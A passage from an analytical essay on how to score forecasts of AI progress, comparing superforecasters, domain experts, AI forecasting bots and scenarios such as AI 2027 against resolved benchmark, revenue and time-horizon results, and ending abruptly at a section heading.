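Question writers can reduce the problem by choosing questions whose outcomes have different causes. Another option is to give related questions less weight, as Metaculus does for some of the questions in its bot tournaments.

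### Questions that can only resolve yes

Distant deadlines also skew early scoring, because most of the questions that have resolved by then will have resolved yes. A question such as "Will this happen by the end of 2040?" can resolve yes in any year, but it can't resolve no until 2040 is over (unless the event becomes impossible).

Suppose there are 100 such questions and each event has a 40% chance of happening by the deadline. Iris correctly says 40% for all of them, while Jack says 70%. By the end of 2030, 10 of the events have happened, and by the end of 2040, 40 have.

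| When the scoring takes place | Resolved questions | Iris's Brier score | Jack's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 10 yes, 0 no | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| End of 2040 | 40 yes, 60 no | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Jack looks far better for years, although Iris is right. Someone who said 100% to everything would have a perfect score in 2030. More questions wouldn't help, because this bias doesn't average out. Counting every unresolved question as a no would create the opposite bias, favoring people who give low probabilities.

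LEAP's question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems is like this, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles it 14 years before its 2040 deadline. The median expert, who said 60%, gets a Brier score of 0.16, while someone who said 95% gets 0.0025. If AI had made no headway on these problems, skeptics would not have received good scores for their forecasts until 2041.

The best solution is to ask about earlier dates too. If Iris had also said that each event had a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2030, and Jack had said 25%, all 100 shorter questions would resolve together. Iris would score 0.090 and Jack 0.113, which would put them in the right order.

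Even on questions with short deadlines, the bias remains until the deadline passes. The 5% forecast that Alexander cites for a Millennium Prize Problem was a miss. But if the same forecasters also gave 5% to other AI milestones for 2026, the ones that don't happen can't count in their favor until January.

### Rare events

Suppose each of 100 possible disasters has a 1% chance of happening. Kofi says 1% for each and Lena says 3%. For each disaster that doesn't happen, Kofi's Brier score is better than Lena's by 0.0008. For each one that does, his score is worse by 0.039, which cancels his gains from 49 non-events. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 happens, in which case someone who said 0% for each would beat them both.

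By the formula above, it takes about 780 questions to tell Kofi from Lena, roughly as many as it takes to tell a forecast of 50% from one of 60%. This number is approximate because only about eight of the disasters would happen. In a mixed set of questions, their disagreement would hardly affect the ranking. A forecaster who says 60% instead of 40% for one ordinary event that then happens gains 0.20, as much as Kofi gains on Lena from 250 disasters that don't happen. But a threefold difference in the chance of a disaster could matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing it.

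A different scoring rule can at least give forecasters a reason to estimate small probabilities carefully. MacKay describes a proper score for earthquakes in which a forecaster who gives probability *q* receives 1 − *q* whether or not there is an earthquake, plus ln(*q*), a negative number, if there is one. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the reward when there is no earthquake from about 1 to 0.9, but cuts the penalty when there is one from 13.8 to 2.3. This improves the incentives, but telling the forecasters apart still requires waiting for earthquakes.

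### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, and it backed the claim with tests of equal accuracy. The one-sided *p*-value for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41. If that system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. The *p*-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Many of the confidence intervals also overlapped substantially, which the institute said fit parity better than an AI lead.

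A high *p*-value is good evidence of parity only if the test could have detected a meaningful difference, and on some of the questions it probably couldn't. Half of the questions in each round are "market questions", which come from forecasting platforms and which forecasters see with a recent market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 Brier points on these questions and that the superforecasters' median forecast beat the market by 0.017. But only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved. If we treat Dominus's two confidence intervals as independent, the true gap between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.03 in Cassi's. That is a wide range, given that the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*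 equated an overall gap of 0.017 with about a year of progress in large language models (LLMs).

When many AI systems compete, some will look good by luck. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price they saw, while none did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters (*p* = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that it is fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it already led the same leaderboard.

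Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, has raised several objections to the parity claim. One, in *Not So Fast*, is that the people who made the 2024 forecasts worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. This is a strong objection for anyone choosing between an AI system and a team of superforecasters, since ForecastBench didn't test such a team.

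The age of the human forecasts matters mainly because the latest AI systems have answered entirely different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, and the adjustment seems to work well enough on market questions. When Dominus corrected for the mix of easy and hard questions the superforecasters had faced, their lead over the market changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The published index is less dependable over time. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters ahead of the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

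Good Judgment also suspects AI systems of copying market prices, since forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. The superforecasters were shown prices too, and some of their written explanations mention them, so access to prices isn't a reason to think the comparison favors AI. But it does limit what ForecastBench can show about forecasting without market prices. Dominus reports that the institute's own simple AI forecasters scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 that anyone would get by always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is still worse than the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it exactly.

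Another complaint is that many of the questions favor AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes superforecasters on the LEAP panel who thought AI had an advantage on weather, sports and financial data. The institute agrees that AI may have an advantage on questions built from data series, which is why it emphasized Cassi's result on market questions. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in fall 2026, which should settle some of these arguments.

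Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, because its professional forecasters ("Pros") and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026 it compared a team of ten Pros with a team of ten bots, chosen for their results on other questions. For a yes/no question, the bots' score was 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. Over 99 questions the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier they had averaged −20.03. If the Pros gave the actual outcome 60%, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it 49%, and −1.25 would mean that they gave it 59%. The improvement over the year is much too large to be due to chance. The gap narrowed further in summer, to −0.26, but that change could easily be chance, since Wilson gives a *p*-value of 0.784 for it.

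Individual rankings look better for the humans. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. But they could see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions, so they probably shared much of their luck. The ranking also used total scores, which penalized bots for missing questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had the fifth-best average in the spring top 20 but came 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, the summer Metaculus Cup, a bot was leading in August and bots held half of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard is public.

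The best AI systems and the best human forecasters now score too closely for tournaments of this size to show which is better. In spring, the gap between the Metaculus teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points across questions. With that much variation, confirming a true difference of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. At about 100 shared questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, that would take more than five years, and the bots would have changed considerably long before then.

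## Who has been accurate about AI progress so far

The XPT is the best place to start because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions at the same time. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute counted 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts.

Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. Then they joined teams, argued with each other and revised their forecasts. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed few minds. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that debate will settle disagreements about AI, but it makes the scores easier to interpret because the two groups remained distinct.

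The experts weren't typical of their fields. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited them partly through organizations that work on existential risk. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the XPT report as quoted by one reader in the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Another commenter gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts who finished were therefore unusually committed, and probably more interested in the risks of AI than most AI researchers were in 2022.

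### Four surprises

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Three of the AI questions asked how well AI would do on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute worked out how much probability each group had given to what happened:

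| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Because benchmark scores are numerical, the first three rows presumably give the forecast chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. About one result in ten should fall in the top tenth of a well-calibrated forecaster's distribution. For the superforecasters, two of the three benchmark results did, and the third was almost in the top fifth. The experts' forecasts were also too low, but by a large margin only on MATH and MMLU.

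These misses probably had a common cause, since the same improvements in language models raised scores on all three benchmarks. If the luck on any two of them had a correlation of 0.5, the three would count as only 1.5 independent questions. The safer conclusion is that the superforecasters badly misjudged how fast language models would improve, rather than making three separate mistakes.

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for AI winning Olympiad gold was a bad miss, but that question could resolve by 2025 only if AI won early. If AI had not won gold until 2035, the question would not be among the 38 resolved ones, and forecasters who expected an earlier win would not yet have been marked down for it.

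The XPT's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### Expertise or optimism

The experts gave all four outcomes higher probabilities than the superforecasters did, which could mean that knowing about AI helps people forecast it. But the experts also expected more progress on climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

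Domain experts may simply expect more technological progress than superforecasters do, which would explain all six results. How skilled they look would then depend on whether a technology beats expectations or disappoints. Real expertise in AI would also explain the AI results, and six questions are too few to determine which explanation is right.

Alternatively, the experts may be hopeful about their own fields rather than about technology in general, since people who expect a technology to matter are more likely to make a career of it. The institute compared superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own domains, so the AI and climate forecasts seem to come from different specialists. Checking whether the AI specialists were also too hopeful about hydrogen would test this directly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that, compared with other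 participants, AI experts expected AI capabilities somewhat sooner and gave a higher chance of very fast economic growth, but that is consistent with both explanations.

Until someone separates the two, giving the experts extra weight because of these four questions is partly a bet that AI will keep beating expectations. That may well be a good bet, but the four questions don't yet show that the experts are better forecasters.

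### A tie overall, and two simple rules

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The institute also tested educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

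Both groups were much more accurate than the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two rules that require no judgment: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

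Simple rules did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks are rarely like that, so this result doesn't show that simple rules are good enough for AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, where the best score rose from 2% to 25% within months of the benchmark's release in November 2024. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong, and a benchmark that new has hardly any trend to extend.

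For the same reason, the overall tie doesn't show that the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI. It comes mostly from questions about other things. On AI specifically, the experts did better, with the doubts about optimism that go with it. (The institute also found no significant relationship between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk.)

### Other forecasts from the years around ChatGPT

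Other forecasters also underestimated language models, as the XPT's superforecasters did. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest for professional forecasters on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that they expected the best MATH score to be about 13% by the middle of 2022, but it reached 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Forecasts were too low again in a follow-up contest for 2023.

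The record of machine learning specialists is less clear. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. But Sarma and colleagues report that the best forecasts in Steinhardt's contests came from Metaculus and from people who knew machine learning, while forecasters on Hypermind, a prediction platform, were the least accurate. Both accounts may be right, because a specialist who forecasts a particular benchmark has probably looked at its recent history, which most specialists have no reason to do.

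Surveys of AI researchers reach many more specialists, but they mainly cover distant events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed machine learning researchers in mid-2022 and again in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that between the two surveys, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier. Neither event has happened, so the forecasts can't yet be scored. But a group whose date moves by 13 years in one year was either badly surprised or never had a firm view, and in both cases the earlier date deserved little weight.

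The oldest survey in the series, from 2016, asked about narrower milestones, and the predicted dates for many of them have now passed. Researchers' predictions scored only slightly better than answering 50% to every question. The dates were not clearly biased early or late, since shifting them all in either direction would have worsened the score.

On Metaculus, the early forecasts may even have erred the other way, toward faster progress than occurred. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of this bias. Prieto then analyzed a newer set of 111 questions, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. Prieto evaluated Metaculus's combined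 forecast as it stood when each question closed, so the results are a poor guide to how accurate the platform's forecasts were years ahead.

Alexander's claim that the best forecasters have underestimated AI every year therefore fits the record from 2021 onward better than the record before it. The reason may simply be that people forecast from recent progress, and language models sped that progress up.

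### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and posts on X to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

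Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results:

| | Latest figure when forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
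| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(Some people answered before OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.)

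These forecasts were much more accurate on benchmarks than the XPT's. They were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. The RE-Bench forecast may also have been a little low, because the result might have been higher if anyone had tested the strongest models of late 2025.

Part of the improvement must come from the shorter horizon, since a year leaves less time for surprises than two or three. But these forecasters also followed AI closely and expected it to move fast, and we can't tell from the survey how much each of these factors helped. Within the group, expecting fast progress didn't help. People who thought human-level AI would come by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but scored slightly worse, though not significantly so.

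The revenue forecast is the most instructive miss. The respondents were probably more bullish about AI than almost anyone, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by nearly half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure. Starting from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Many respondents said they were extending past growth of two to three times a year, which is usually a sound method but made their forecasts too low in this case.

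The respondents did no better on risk. They forecast whether OpenAI would raise its models' official risk ratings in several areas during the year. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but many respondents made the same mistake on the weapons question. They argued that AI was unlikely to invent new threats, although the higher rating required only that AI give novices meaningful help.

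### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. It depicts AI taking over coding in 2027 and becoming superintelligent the same year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, estimated that measurable progress in the scenario's first few months had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, changes expected to take a year would take about 18 months.

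The exact figure depends on how one averages. Taking each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of their 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative about the speed of AI progress than direct measures of capability. Their argument is reasonable, and it's to their credit that they make it even though it makes their own record look worse.

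The forecast for METR's time horizon is more ambiguous. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that an AI can complete with a given rate of success. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the authors' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The forecast was either accurate or about 50% too fast, depending on which curve is used.

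*AI 2027* and the AI Digest survey overlap on two subjects, SWE-bench Verified scores and AI company revenue. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. *AI 2027* did far better than the survey on revenue. It predicted that its leading company would make $18 billion a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The survey's median forecast was only $16 billion for three companies combined. *AI 2027* drew on a few more months of data, but that can't account for much of such a large gap.

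The scenario also overestimated how fast company valuations would rise and how much AI would speed up AI research, and expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals when the real lead was two months at most. Its authors judge that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, as was most of the growth in computing power. But where their numbers were clearly off, they were mostly too aggressive. This suggests that the forecasters who expect the fastest progress are not always the most accurate.

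It also matters when a forecaster held the views being graded. The 65% grade applies to the views Lifland and colleagues held in April 2025, which they have since revised twice. Their forecasts moved later during 2025, and in February 2026 Lifland's median date for full automation of coding was still in the early 2030s. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, would likely arrive in 2027.

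### Predictions without probabilities

Many well-known predictions about AI come without a probability, which makes them hard to score. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions publicly. Of 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial success counts as half.

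Whether 48% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were. It would be remarkable if each event had looked 20% likely beforehand, but poor if each had looked 80% likely. The editors deserve credit for publishing their misses, which most commentators don't do, but we can't use their record to decide how much weight to give their next prediction.

*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to judge. "On track" is a generous grade, since a prediction can receive it and still turn out false. It would be more useful to know how confident Aschenbrenner was in each prediction and how confident an informed skeptic would have been at the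 time.

### Early results for 2026

The early benchmark forecasts from LEAP's experts have been inaccurate. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030.

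A reader objected that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. When LEAP asked the question, four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems, or 20%. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to that combined total.

The objection is right that the result is weak evidence of AI's abilities. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and with several companies testing models, one of them could well get lucky. But the experts were forecasting the best score that any model would achieve. On a small test with many entrants, the best score is likely to be lucky, and a good forecaster would have allowed for that. So the experts did miss, even if the size of the miss exaggerates how far AI exceeded their expectations.

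Forecasts of METR's time horizon had a similar problem. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The figure at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the time horizon had grown by about four-fifths of the amount that experts and superforecasters expected by December.

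### A top forecaster's own scorecard

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who now works at METR, came third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about 24 hours with 50% success. Her upper limit at 80% confidence was about 40 hours. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by year-end, so she had already allowed for some acceleration.

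In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast now looked much too conservative and that she would guess more than 100 hours. She may well have been right to change her mind, but METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test had too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. This uncertainty makes it hard to score anyone's forecast of time horizons.

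Cotra also chose ten less technical milestones for the end of 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five about a 20% chance. She checked them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the likelier ones, beating a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old would and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel. Among the less likely ones, nobody had yet seen AI organize a wedding, but it had proved new theorems that top mathematics journals might publish, although it was unclear whether it could write the papers without help.

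Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her error looks smaller when measured against her own probabilities, which imply that about five of the ten events would happen by the end of the year. If those were spread evenly, about three would have happened by mid-August, and three or four actually had. Mathematics advanced faster than she expected, but the rest of her list is consistent with good calibration. She adds that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

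### Superforecasters change places with experts

The skepticism that made superforecasters less accurate in the XPT has faded. By spring 2026, they expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected. Someone who relied only on experts because they had done better on AI benchmarks in the XPT would have forecast slower progress.

The superforecasters have also changed their broader expectations faster than the experts have. In 2025 and 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which is still slightly lower. Superforecasters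 are known for updating readily, but they also started lower and so had more room to rise.

Both groups' forecasts for the eight-hour tasks may still be too late. According to Cotra, METR's 50% time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year. If the 80% horizon grows at a similar rate, it will rise from about three hours in May 2026 to eight hours about ten months later, in early 2027. The superforecasters' forecast of 2028 and the experts' forecast of 2030 both imply a marked slowdown. They may have had good reasons to expect one, or they may have doubted that METR could build tests long enough to measure an eight-hour horizon. But if progress continues at its old pace, the superforecasters will have been wrong by less than the experts this time.

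## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to long-range questions

Most scored AI forecasts looked no more than about three years ahead. Anyone who uses those scores, or the title of superforecaster, to choose people for questions about 2040 assumes that the skill needed to forecast well over nine months is the same one needed over ten or thirty years.

### Reasons for and against

Some good habits don't depend on the horizon. People who have learned not to say 90% when they should say 70% can avoid that mistake on distant questions too. Starting from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, also works over decades if the forecaster converts it correctly. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

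1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 10% chance in five years therefore becomes 41% over 25 years.

But a tournament can also reward habits that fail over longer periods. Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, and Mona, who thinks that things rarely change, always says 0%. On one-year questions, this worsens her Brier score by an average of 0.0009 points, too little to notice. Over 25 years, the event has a 53% chance of happening, and the same habit worsens her score by an average of 0.28 points, about 300 times as much.

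Base rates also go out of date when the world changes, as they did for people who extrapolated from AI progress before language models. Forecasters have little chance to learn from such mistakes, since a career is long enough for only one or two rounds of 25-year forecasts. Knowledge of the subject may also matter more at long range. Someone who reads the news carefully can often tell whether a law will pass by June, but forecasting what a technology will do in 2045 may require understanding what holds it back now. A tournament record is weak evidence of whether a forecaster has that understanding.

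### Three to five years ahead

In Expert Political Judgment, a study that preceded the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock had specialists make short-term and long-term forecasts of events in four countries each, two inside their specialty and two outside it. Atanasov and Himmelstein list the correlations Tetlock reported in 2005, which were 0.53 between short-term and long-term calibration and 0.44 between short-term and long-term discrimination.

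In later tournaments, researchers found similar correlations between accuracy on one set of short-range questions and accuracy on another. Lengthening the horizon therefore seems to have done little to weaken the correlation, although the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

However, "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's data usually looked only three to five years ahead, and "short-term" ones looked one or two (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). Some of the same luck also affected both scores, because they covered the same countries. For example, an expert who correctly expected a regime to last could gain on both.

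Experts' scores correlated less strongly across subjects than across time horizons. The correlation between their scores inside and outside their specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. Asking geopolitical superforecasters to forecast AI in 2040 would change both the subject and the horizon.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from a side project of the same study. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) published the scores in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*,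 after the last forecasts came due in 2022.

The samples were small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers decided who was an expert from people's own accounts of their careers and writing. They counted four nuclear experts in 1988, eleven in 1997, and nine experts on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists. Most people spent about an hour on the nuclear questions. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of all answers were 0%.

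These are the average Brier scores:

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score from assigning every candidate a probability equal to the observed frequency of change. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the score is a demanding standard.

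On nuclear weapons, the experts did better than non-experts by an average of 0.40 standard deviations of the gap between the two groups' scores, a moderate effect. On borders, non-experts did better by 0.08 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant.

Accuracy also fell faster on borders, where errors grew by about 0.005 Brier points a year, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons. Border changes were more common, which tends to produce larger errors, but that doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the base-rate score worsened by 0.08 on both subjects between 5 and 25 years. Over the same range, the border forecasters' scores worsened by 0.09 and the nuclear experts' by only 0.03. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy lasts longer where some forecasters have an early advantage. The data fit that idea, but two subjects are weak evidence for a general rule.

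The nuclear result also depends on very few events, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. On the 25-year questions, experts gave those changes an average probability of 72% and non-experts gave them 52%, which accounts for a little over half of the experts' advantage. The rest comes from experts giving lower probabilities to changes that didn't happen, 9% against 13%. The paper's significance test treats 126 combinations of candidate, year and horizon as separate results, which makes the experts' advantage look more certain than it is.

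The horizons also overlap. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so a forecast that gave this a high probability in 1997 counts as a success whether it covered 5, 10 or 25 years. Separate questions about years 6 to 25 would have tested long-range skill more cleanly.

Tetlock and colleagues report that experts still did better than non-experts on the hard cases alone, which suggests that their advantage came from more than following the news closely enough to rule out countries such as Sweden and Brazil. The narrowest definition of a hard case covers only the three countries that went on to test weapons, which would favor anyone who gave high probabilities to everything. The experts' advantage also held under a broader, more convincing definition that includes Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. Experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a probability above 50%, the event failed to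 happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

The study compared experts with non-experts rather than people with good and bad forecasting records, so it is decent evidence for consulting specialists on some distant questions but no evidence for consulting tournament winners.

It is also hard to predict on which subjects expertise will improve forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues think nuclear experts did well because building a bomb depends on engineering principles that specialists understand, whereas nobody has equally reliable principles for predicting border changes. AI progress depends both on engineering and on decisions by companies, investors and governments, so it could resemble either subject.

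### What accurate forecasters believe about the distant future

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. These were the average answers:

| | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No one had used such a weapon by 2022, so the experts scored better on the first two questions. But their lead depends on a single event not having happened. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The choice between the groups hardly affects the forecast for 2097 anyway, because their long-range answers are almost the same.

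The XPT gave a similar result with more people. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100.

The correlations relate forecasters' accuracy on near questions to their beliefs about distant ones. They can't show whether short-range skill carries over, because that depends on how accurate those beliefs are, which nobody can score before 2100.

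Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 10%. The skilled forecasters all say between 9% and 11%, while half of the unskilled ones say 1% and half say 19%. Skill carries over perfectly in this example, yet both groups have the same average estimate, so the correlation between short-range accuracy and the estimates is zero.

In the XPT, the more accurate forecasters had no distinctive view, such as that the risks are unusually high, although noise in scores from only 38 questions could hide a modest tendency. The choice of forecasters therefore matters less, because giving extra weight to the most accurate quarter of participants should hardly change the median risk estimate, whether or not they deserve it. It would be useful to know whether the most accurate participants agree with each other more than the least accurate do, although agreement wouldn't prove them right.

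### Old predictions about technology

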